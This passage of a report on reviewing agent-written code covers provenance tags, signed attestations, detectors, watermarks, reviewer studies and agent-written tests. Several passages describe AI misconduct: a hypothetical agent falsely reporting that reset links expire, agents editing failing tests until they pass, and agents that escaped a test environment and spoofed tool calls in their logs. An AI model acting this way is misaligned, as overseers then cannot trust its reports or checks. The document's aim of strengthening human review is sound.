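A missing tag is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the change. Suppose agents write half of a project's pull requests and one in ten of these carries a tag. Of 100 pull requests, 95 then have no tag, and agents wrote 45 of those. Seeing no tag lowers the probability that an agent wrote the change only from 50% to about 47%. The presence of a tag is much stronger evidence that an agent did, since people have little reason to invent one.

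### Line-level records

Agent Trace, a draft format published in January 2026, lets coding tools record which lines of a file came from a person and which from an AI, and link each range of lines to the conversation that produced it. Some developers already label AI-generated code by hand. Kashif and colleagues collected 613 files from GitHub with comments declaring that code was AI-generated, sometimes including the prompt. A comment at the top of a file doesn't show which parts it covers, and commenting on every snippet is tedious to do and maintain.

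These records go out of date as people edit, because lines move and a person may change half of what an agent wrote. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes. A tool that doesn't support the format can also rewrite a file without updating the record. If the record attributed all 900 lines of the password reset to the agent, it would show that the developer had typed none of them, but not whether the developer had read them.

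### Saved session records

A session record can show which requirements the developer stated and which the agent added. Entire, a company that builds tools for agent-written code, saves a checkpoint with each agent-generated commit. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists the checkpoint's contents as the transcript, the prompts, the files the agent touched, its tool calls and its token usage. Entire stores the checkpoints on a separate branch of the same repository. Delta, a tool from the code editor company Zed, goes further by letting developers write, review and merge changes inside the conversation with the agent, without opening a pull request.

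It is unknown whether any of this improves review. Treude and Baltes examined 50 announcements, policies and essays published between October 2025 and October 2026 about how agents are changing collaboration. Twenty-two described lost provenance as a problem, meaning that nobody preserves the prompts, actions and decisions behind generated code. The 22 came mostly from vendors and included every document from Entire and Zed. None tested whether session records help reviewers find defects. The sample does not represent the whole industry, but companies that sell session storage would have had good reason to publish a favourable result.

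A record of the agent's session could help a reviewer by showing that the agent abandoned a requirement halfway through, or hinder them by taking up an hour they would have spent on the code. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that compares four conditions: the diff alone, the diff with the prompt, the diff with a short summary of the reasoning, and the diff with the full session. They will measure defects found, false alarms, review time and whether reviewers correctly accept or reject each change.

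An ordinary session record is also limited as evidence because anyone with write access to where the team stores it, possibly including the agent, can edit it.

### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about how software was made or checked. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production, defines the most common form. For the password reset, the process would have four steps.

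1. Identify the change by its digest, a short code computed from data in such a way that altering the data changes the code. Git already names each commit by a digest that covers the files, the message, the author field and the digest of the preceding commit. The commit's identifier therefore fixes the exact 900 lines and the history they build on.
2. Write the statement. An in-toto statement has a subject (here the commit, with its digest), a predicate type that identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate that contains the claims themselves.
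3. Sign it. The signing service wraps the statement in an envelope and uses a private key to compute a signature over the contents. Anybody with the matching public key can check that the signature fits those contents, and changing one character makes the check fail.
4. Verify it before merging. The verifier takes the commit's identifier from the repository itself, compares it with the subject, checks the signature and confirms that the signer is one it accepts. It then applies the team's policy, a set of rules such as "the statement names an owner" and "the model is on the approved list".

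Sigstore is a free signing service that spares signers the difficulty of keeping a private key safe for years. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account, and signs with a key that is valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so others can later confirm that it was made while the key was valid.

The policy also has to reject a change that has no attestation. This is easy to get wrong on GitHub, because a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied. A check that skips commits without an attestation would therefore let them through.

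SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for this kind of evidence in two tracks. The build track covers how source code becomes a finished program. Level 1 requires a record of how the build happened, level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and level 3 requires a service that stops builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. The source track, added in version 1.2, covers the code itself. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 adds preserved history with attestations, level 3 adds continuously enforced technical controls, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

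The build track would show that the company's program came from the commit with the faulty password reset. At the highest source level, the person who submits a change counts as one of the two people required, so one colleague's approval could be enough even if the developer who submitted the agent's code had never read it.

### Agentic Process Evidence

In-toto can record that a named step produced a named artifact, but it has no standard way to record that particular agent sessions affected a particular commit. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a predicate for this. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would store the evidence. Their paper describes a design and does not report its use in practice.

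The main fields are below, with invented values for the password reset.

| Field | Content | Password-reset example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The outcome and its digest | The commit on the company's main branch |
| processType | The kind of work | Code development |
| providers | Coding tool, agent and models | The tool and its version, the model requested and the model used |
| sessionsLogs | Address and digest of each session log | One log |
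| tools | Tools the agent called | Reading files, writing files, running commands |
| contextArtifacts | Policies and other inputs the agent received | The company's security guidelines |
| custom.requirements | The tasks | A ticket asking for reset links that expire after 15 minutes |
| result | How the process ended | Completed |
| owner | The person who answers for the change | The developer's email address |
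| reviewers | People who oversaw the work | The same developer |

The statement also records when the work began and ended. Every statement must name an owner, but session logs and reviewers are optional in the general format. When a developer works alongside the agent, both become mandatory, and the proposal names that developer as owner and reviewer, so a completed reviewer field does not mean that a second person looked at the code. A policy that requires independent review has to check that the two fields name different people.

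In the proposed system, software attached to the coding tool captures each session and sends the log to a registry. When the developer or the agent commits the work, the software signs a statement that cites every log by its digest. Before merging or deployment, a gate fetches the statement and logs, recomputes the digests, and blocks the change if anything is missing or does not match.

Comparing fields cannot determine whether code meets a requirement written in prose. To check the agent's conduct, such as whether it followed the company's guidelines, Kainan and Hershman add a second evaluator, which may be a language model. It reads the session logs and issues its own signed verdict. The signature does not make the verdict more accurate, and Kainan and Hershman give no figures for how often such an evaluator is right.

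### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a given key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. As Kainan and Hershman state, it does not show that the contents are true or include everything relevant. If the developer drafted half of the password reset in another AI tool and pasted it in, the collector never receives that session, and the validly signed statement lists one session instead of two.

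Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, describes a stronger system with the same limit. It publishes a digest of each recorded step on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite, so outsiders can detect whether someone has backdated, reordered or deleted steps. But the operator can still invent a prompt or a result before publishing its digest, and the ledger will preserve the invention. Santos recommends simpler services, including Sigstore's public log, for anyone who needs only a reliable date.

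The value of the signature therefore depends on who collected the information. If the agent can edit its own log or use the signing key, a signed log is only the agent's account of itself. Kainan and Hershman cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The investigation found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman's design keeps the log store and the key where the agent's tools can't reach them, but the company still has to trust the collector and whoever administers it.

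### When there is no record

Reviewers often have only suspicion to go on when judging whether AI wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files because it looked AI-generated. More than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor replied that he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no trace of an agent, and nothing else in the repository could show whether he was right.

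Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can do better. They took 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed every explicit mention of an agent and trained detectors to distinguish agent commits from human ones. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 means guessing. Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a human one had 10. With the code change alone, the AUC was 0.716.

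A detector with an AUC of 0.859 can still be wrong about most of the commits it flags, because few commits come from agents. Agents made 5.9% of the commits here, or 59 in every 1,000. Suppose a detector correctly flags 35 of those 59 and wrongly flags 7.5% of the other 941, or about 71. Only 35 of its 106 flags, or 33%, would be correct. The best precision that Horikawa and colleagues measured on the full test set was similar, at 33.2%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they counted every commit without a recognised signature as "human", and some of the apparent false alarms may be undisclosed agent work.

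Detectors also become outdated quickly. When tested on agents absent from its training data, one common method scored 0.524 for Claude Code, barely above chance. Another detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits used a familiar message template. A contributor who wants to avoid detection can start by writing shorter commit messages.

*AgenTag* (2026) reported better results, identifying undisclosed agent involvement from a pull request's text with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.85. But its test used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, which makes high precision much easier to achieve. It too found that the code itself added almost nothing. In a widely used dataset, it also found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled human disclosed an agent's help.

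A detector of AI-written code can keep false positives rare by flagging only the clearest cases. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested one on 19,445 files written before 2022, when coding agents did not exist. At a strict threshold, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.81% of the files. At the threshold that maximised overall accuracy, it flagged between 4.7% and 10.0%. Even the strict threshold could flag about 16 files in a repository of 2,000 human-written files. The scores can help a team decide what to review first, but they are too weak to justify accusing a contributor.

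Watermarking plants a hidden signal in code while the model is generating it. In *PromptMark*, Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026) instruct the model to prefer names and comments that begin with letters selected by a secret key. A detector with the key counts how often names and comments begin with those letters. If 55% of names in ordinary code do, an ordinary file with 40 names should contain about 22 such names. Finding 34 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 files, under the normal approximation that the method uses.

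On short Python exercises the watermark was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the comments reduced this to 0.95. The AUC fell to 0.71 when Fahad and colleagues asked another AI model to paraphrase the code and rename variables where necessary. Programmers routinely rename variables when tidying code, so they can remove a watermark without meaning to. The method also works only if somebody added the instruction when the model wrote the code, so a reviewer who finds no watermark in the password reset can't infer who wrote it.

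### Audits, incidents and private data

Detailed records are most clearly useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a company learns that attackers had compromised a plug-in its agents used in March. If the company can search the session logs in its registry by tool, it can list the sessions that called the plug-in and the commits they affected. Without such records, it would have to treat every change since March as suspect. The kernel's shorter tag allows less of this tracing, because "LLM" does not identify the model.

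The same logs are a liability because a session may contain customers' data, unreleased plans and passwords that the agent came across while running commands. Entire stores its checkpoints in the repository, so anyone may be able to read them if the project is public. The problem is worse on a public blockchain because, as Santos warns, published contents stay public, so a team has to scan them for secrets before publishing, and a company with private code would need to encrypt them.

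A team can reduce the conflict by storing the signed statement separately from the log. The statement is short, contains little sensitive material and can stay with the code for years. The log can go into restricted storage with a deletion date. Once the company deletes the log, the statement still lists the owner, the model and the tools, but nobody can look up what the agent did. The digest can then only authenticate any copy that somebody kept. How long to keep the logs depends on how late the team expects to discover problems, which could be a year or more for a fault like the one in the password reset.

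For low-risk changes, the author field and an accurate tag may be enough, since they at least show the reviewer whom to ask. A signed statement and a stored log are easier to justify for code that handles passwords or money, mainly because investigators may need them, though nobody has yet shown that they improve the review itself.

### What the records show about the password reset

Suppose the company keeps all five records. The author field names the developer, and a tag marks the code and tests as LLM-written. The line-level record attributes all 900 lines to the agent. The session log contains the developer's request for links that expire after 15 minutes, then the agent's work, then the agent's closing message that the links do expire after 15 minutes. The attestation ties the log to the commit and names the developer as owner.

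The company's policy accepts the change because the signature is valid, the statement names an owner, the model is on the approved list and the log matches its digest. All of that is accurate, but a link from last spring still opens the account. The signature also protects the agent's false closing message against tampering.

The agent never compared the expiry time with the clock. A patient reader could notice this in the log, but no more easily than in the diff, because the log contains the same 900 lines with a long conversation around them. The request is more useful because it states the 15-minute requirement in the developer's own words, independent of the README. If a customer later reports a break-in through an old link, the company will also know which developer to call and which other changes came from the same session.

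## Reading code that looks right

A reviewer who checks the password-reset diff for the 15-minute limit will find it in several places. One line sets a constant of 15 minutes, another adds it to the current time, and a third stores the result in a database column called `expires_at`. A few hundred lines later, a short function looks up the code in the link, confirms that the account is active and lets the customer choose a new password. The function never compares `expires_at` with the current time. This is hard to spot because each line in the function is correct and a diff doesn't mark where a line is missing.

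The names make the gap harder to notice. Someone who has just read `expires_at` and a comment saying that links expire after 15 minutes already believes that links expire, and reads the checking function with that assumption. Agents also seldom point out where their work is weak. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examines real sessions with coding agents, found that they rarely signal uncertainty and that agents such as Claude Code stop to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

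Generated code has shown a similar fault before. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written code with the output of three AI models, some of them now old. In the Python samples, an automatic checker found very large numbers of functions that listed an input but never used it. All three models produced such functions, and the paper suggests that they often copied the inputs from a function's description without writing code that needed them. The checker would not flag the password reset, because storing a value in a database counts as using it.

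### How often people catch a silent defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice faults like this. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

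Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got.

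| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, for instance by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants checked the code, but in 29 of the 43 misses they never checked a particular requirement. Asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to examine also counted as a general check.

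Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time needed to repair the defect. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

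The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown participants how their earlier solutions turned out. People checked about as often as before, but aimed their checks better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and a recent failure may also briefly sharpen attention. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is only weak evidence that one good result can restore a reviewer's trust.

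The 39% does not carry over directly to professional review. The participants were 25 years old on average, and most rated their Python as intermediate. Catch rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. An experienced reviewer might do better than the participants on a single function, but the password reset is much longer, at 900 lines.

### What complexity and labels do to judgement

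Complex code makes reviewers more likely to accept a wrong change. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision, a small edit that a reviewer can accept or reject with one click. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code, with a label attributing the revision to a person or an AI. The researchers also controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could distinguish accepting a wrong revision from rejecting a right one.

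Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who struggle to follow code rely on quick judgements and whatever suggestion is at hand. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no supported evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Labels may still matter, and accepting one small edit is a narrower decision than merging a pull request.

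*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise estimate for one company. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a Level 1 engineer or a far more senior principal engineer, and whether the commit message disclosed help from AI.

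The disclosure changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). The senior title raised those ratings by 0.18 and ratings of the code itself by 0.15. Engineers judged identical code less readable and less secure when a junior had supposedly written it. A senior title may therefore help the password reset change more than an AI tag hurts it.

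The disclosure said only that AI had assisted, so the result may not hold for code that an agent wrote almost alone. Nearly all the participants (97.8%) themselves used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues discuss an earlier study, at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers who had not adopted AI tools did penalize engineers for using them. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure.

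Neither label changed the number of comments. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, yet some engineers left no comments on them, and partway through the researchers began to require at least one comment. They did not report how many bugs the engineers found, so the experiment measures opinions of the code more than success in checking it.

### Why stated caution and behaviour differ

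Reviewers describe themselves as much warier than these experiments suggest. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues found that 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-authored changes less than human-authored ones. They also asked respondents what they would typically do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. For an AI-authored change, 43.9% would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Another 5.5% would approve the AI-authored change and document the uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for a human-authored one.

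The survey's design probably widened these gaps, because the AI version of each question again came second, on the same page as the human one. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but we can't tell how much of the difference would remain if the order were randomized. Even with this design, about 35% of respondents reported equal or higher trust in AI-authored changes.

The survey and the experiments also compare different things. A respondent thinking about AI-authored pull requests may picture large changes from strangers, with tests that check little. The experiments kept the code the same and changed only the label. A reviewer could reasonably be stricter with the AI-authored changes they receive and still judge two identical functions alike when only their labels differ.

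People may also misjudge how carefully they read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They labelled each of these passages for some participants and not for others.

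Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many said they had read these passages more thoroughly, but their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as before. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that the label made people spend more time on the code but not read it more thoroughly. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, because someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it. The study also did not count how many of its planted faults people found.

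Most importantly for merge decisions, a rule about doubt works only when the reviewer has a doubt. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 43 defects and were confident in their work for 34 of them. Refusing to hand in work they rated at 3 or below would have stopped only the other nine. The 43.9% who would block an AI-authored change when uncertain would have no reason to block the password reset if they believed they had seen the expiry working.

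Laboratory tasks may make people look more careless than they are at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would get more checking. But it is hard to know which changes are serious without reading them closely.

### Duplicated code and warmer comments

A function can work correctly and still be a bad addition if the repository already contains one that does the same job. When someone later fixes a bug in one copy, the bug remains in the other. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents add such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project.

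They used a model trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if their wording differs. They then compared every function a pull request added with every function already in the repository, after filtering out those that had only been moved or renamed. The highest similarity became the pull request's redundancy score:

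score = max over new functions f, max over existing functions g, of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the embedding of f, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. Lines added and code complexity barely differed between the two groups, so those common measures would not have revealed the problem. The score describes only the closest match in each pull request, so the agents' nearly doubled average does not mean that they duplicated twice as much code. Both averages also come from a single project.

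Huang and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in review comments from 3,858 pull requests in popular Python repositories. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers infer that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they let duplication through.

That inference goes beyond the data. The study did not check whether reviewers noticed the duplicates, or whether the pull requests that got friendly comments were the ones that contained them. Reviewers may just see little point in getting angry at an agent, and a classifier trained on everyday English can misread technical remarks. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* goes further, citing the study for the claim that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code, although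 the study measured the tone of comments and not how anyone felt about approving.

The duplication may occur because an agent sees only part of a large repository. If so, we would expect reviewers to point agents to code outside the change more often as repositories grow. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found this increase, but it also found one for human pull requests in the same repositories, and only weak evidence that the increase was steeper for agents. Reviewers have reason to look for duplicates in both human and agent changes.

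### A reading procedure

These findings suggest a five-step procedure in which reviewers split the change, write down what it should do, trace the critical cases by hand, search for existing code that does the same job, and stop if nobody can explain a part. None of these studies tested the procedure as a whole, so the argument for it is based on the mistakes people made in them.

Splitting a change reduces how much a reviewer must keep in mind at once. GitHub recommends asking for a smaller pull request when the change touches more than five unrelated files or when the reviewer cannot describe its purpose in one sentence. The password reset can be described in one sentence but still has three parts: creating and emailing the link, checking the link, and replacing the password. The developer can submit these parts separately, or the reviewer can read them one at a time. The part that checks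 the link may be only 60 lines long, but it deserves the most time because it controls who gets into an account.

Splitting has a drawback here, because a reviewer who reads the creating and checking parts separately may find both complete. Shorter code is also not always simpler, so Singh and colleagues' result on complexity does not guarantee that splitting helps.

The reviewer therefore needs a list of what the whole feature should do, written before opening the diff. It should come from the ticket or the developer's original request, because the agent wrote the README. Each item should be a specific case with a result that the reviewer can check:

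- A link opened 14 minutes after the request works.
- A link opened 16 minutes after the request does not.
- A link with an altered code does not work.
- A link that the customer has already used: the request does not cover this, so the reviewer has to ask.

A reviewer who starts with the diff instead tends to take their questions from the code. They can easily end up confirming that `expires_at` is 15 minutes after the request. Seven of the 32 practitioners in the eye-tracking study did use the prompt shown with the code as a requirement, looking back and forth between the two. This shows that reviewers can check code against a prompt, but not that they find more faults when they do.

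Next, the reviewer traces each case through the code with actual values and, at each step, identifies the line that produces the expected result. The trace for a customer who asks for a link at 10:00 and clicks it at 10:16 would look like this.

| Time | What should happen | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Create a link that works until 10:15 | Stores the link's code, with 10:15 in `expires_at` |
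| 10:00 | Email the link | Sends the email |
| 10:16 | Refuse the link | Finds the code, confirms that the account is active and shows the new-password form |

The last row exposes the fault because the reviewer cannot find a line that rejects the link. The 14-minute case would not expose it, since the faulty code handles that case correctly. A reviewer who traces one typical customer from start to finish could therefore spend a long time on the right function and still approve it.

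GitHub also advises tracing the most critical path and allots three minutes of a ten-minute review to it. That looks short for code that controls access to accounts. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught a silent defect spent almost 11 minutes on a single-function task, although this included working with the agent.

Reviewers may also be moving away from this kind of reading. In the survey, 46.2% said they mentally simulate non-trivial logic in AI-authored changes, compared with 56.4% for human-authored ones. More said they run or inspect tests for AI-authored changes (65.0%) than for human-authored ones (52.1%). Running the password reset's 40 tests would not reveal the fault, because they bypass the faulty function. But hand tracing relies on the reader's understanding of the code, so it will miss a fault that depends on something the reader has wrong, such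 as how a library function treats time zones.

Reviewers should search for existing code by behaviour as well as by name, because an agent's duplicate often has a different name. Useful search terms include database columns, library calls and the text of error messages. Suppose the service already emails new customers a link to confirm their address, and the function that checks those links rejects expired ones. Comparing that function with the agent's password-reset version would reveal the missing expiry check, and reusing the existing function for password resets would remove the fault. GitHub recommends that reviewers require this kind of reuse before the merge, not just suggest it, because agents copy patterns they find in a repository and will copy the duplicate too.

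A search for `expires_at` is even quicker. It would find a line that writes the value but none that reads it, so the expiry time has no effect. Reviewers can use the same search to check any limit, permission or setting that a change is supposed to enforce, as long as they think to look for where the program uses it.

The last step is to ask the developer, not the agent, to explain anything that remains unclear. One participant in the eye-tracking study said that strangely complex code written by a person probably had a reason behind it. When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody who knows the reason. Survey respondents seem to recognise this problem, as 29.3% named unclear ownership among their main reasons for pausing the review of an AI-authored change, twice the share who named it for human-authored changes.

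For the password reset, the reviewer could ask which line rejects a 16-minute-old link. A developer who has not read the code may forward the question to the agent and paste back a confident paragraph about `expires_at`. The reviewer needs a line number and an explanation from someone who has traced that case through the code to the line, so neither the pasted paragraph nor a second AI's assurance is enough, however accurate AI reviewers generally are. If nobody can provide both, the change goes back to the developer, even though all 40 tests pass.

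## Checking the tests and documentation an agent wrote

The agent that failed to compare the link's expiry time with the clock also chose what its 40 tests would cover, and none of them uses an expired link. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes this pattern from work with coding agents at Salesforce. An agent misreads an ambiguous requirement early in a job, writes code based on that misreading, then writes tests that confirm the code. All the tests pass, and a reviewer finds no inconsistency in the diff.

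Tests are less likely to catch a mistake when the agent that wrote them made the same mistake in the code. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets the requirement wrong in 10 of every 100 changes. If somebody who has read only the requirement writes tests that catch eight of the ten, 92 changes pass and two of those, about 2%, are wrong. If the agent's own tests catch only two of the ten, 98 changes pass and eight of those are wrong. Passing the agent's tests therefore reduces the chance that a change is wrong only from 10% to about 8%.

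### How tests come to agree with faulty code

A test can miss a mistake if it takes its expected value from the code it checks. The password-reset code stores the lifetime of a link in a constant, `LINK_LIFETIME`, and one of the 40 tests checks that `expires_at` equals the time of the request plus `LINK_LIFETIME`. If the agent had mistakenly set the constant to 15 hours instead of 15 minutes, the expected value would have changed too, and the test would still pass. A test that expected a link requested at 10:00 to expire at 10:15 would fail.

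A stand-in can also replace the code the test is meant to check, as it does in the password reset. Most testing tools have their own words for creating a stand-in, such as `mock`, `patch` or `stub`, so a reviewer can search the test files for those words and check what each stand-in replaces.

Other tests run a lot of code but check very little of what it does. A test might request a password reset and check only that the server responded without an error. Every line it runs counts towards coverage, but the test would still pass if the reset email went to the wrong customer.

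An agent may also weaken a test until it passes. Suppose an existing test expects an error message, but the new code shows a blank page. The agent can make the test pass by repairing the code or by editing the test to accept the blank page. If it edits the test, the reviewer sees a one-line change in the diff but cannot tell from the diff that the test had failed.

Tests that developers write for their own code can have all of these faults too. The best measurement of what a passing test suite can miss is based on tests that people wrote.

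### What stronger tests found

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the repository and a description of the problem, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, including those added with the original human fix. The developers wrote the added tests to check that one fix, so the tests may not distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one.

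In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

A language model wrote the stronger tests in three steps:

1. It read the problem, the human fix and the original tests, and wrote further tests that included unusual inputs. It then loosened any that depended on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
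2. Software traced which lines in the same function or class affected the changed lines or depended on them. The model wrote tests for any of these lines that the tests had not yet run.
3. The model wrote altered versions of the human fix that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version was really wrong or just a different correct solution. If a wrong version passed the strengthened tests, the model added a test to reject it, and if a correct one failed, the model loosened the test responsible.

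Yu and colleagues also measured what each step added.

| Tests in use | Problems where a previously passing patch now failed | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 198 of 500 | 11.3 points |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 251 of 500 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect comes from the first step, writing more cases, including awkward ones. This is encouraging because that step is the simplest. Running the remaining lines added only one point. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects, so high coverage is weak evidence that the tests would detect a fault.

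Two members of the team then examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest were type errors and mishandled limits. The password reset would count as an incomplete fix because its links work correctly for the first 15 minutes.

The 19.78% figure does not apply directly to tests that agents write, because the agents in this study were checked against tests they had not written. Most of those agents are also now at least a year old, and newer ones may produce fewer wrong patches. But an agent that writes its own tests probably won't test for a case it overlooked in the code, so there is little reason to expect those tests to be stricter.

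### When a stronger test asks for too much

A stronger test can also reject a correct patch if it checks for something the problem didn't specify. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 problems and found that 53 had tests that required some peculiarity of the human fix. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the 19.78%.

They call 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, a false-negative rate, which could mislead readers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is the share of problems with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. The two shares could differ widely, because one over-strict test might reject 20 correct patches or none.

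A more cautious estimate leaves out the 53 problems. The stronger tests then still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. So the corrected tests account for about 500 of the rejections, and the main finding holds without them.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task was to add a new way for Django, a framework for building websites, to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The agents wrote 25 patches that did not, and these passed because the original test used the password "secret". A stronger test with a number as the password rejected all 25. The problem, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. A maintainer who knows that some users have them would call the 25 patches wrong, but someone with only the description might call the new test unfair.

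OpenAI's own audit of the benchmark also found tests that did not match the problem descriptions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, which OpenAI had picked because models solved them inconsistently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that the audit therefore cannot show how common such mismatches are across all 500 problems.

The same difficulty can arise in an ordinary review. The request for the password reset doesn't cover links that a customer has already used, and a reviewer might add a test that requires single-use links because they are safer. If that test failed, the failure would show only that the reviewer and the developer had different ideas about the feature, not that the agent had departed from the request.

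### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

Maintainers want more than correct behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The estimate adjusts for variation in maintainers' decisions. If about a fifth of similar patches fail stronger tests, incorrect behaviour that such tests can catch probably explains less than half of those refusals. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches after feedback.

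FrontierCode tries to grade directly whether maintainers would merge a solution. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published the first version in June 2026 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

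The criteria cover more than the code's behaviour. One checks whether the patch changes only the files it needed to, and another runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. Each task's author looked for criteria that were too lenient by acting as a lazy programmer and trying to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass. The author also wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference, to find criteria that were too rigid.

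Blockers can include preferences about design. One task asked for a single function that prints every warning. The model Claude Opus 4.8 used that function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Most maintainers would probably want that fixed, though some would merge the patch and fix it themselves.

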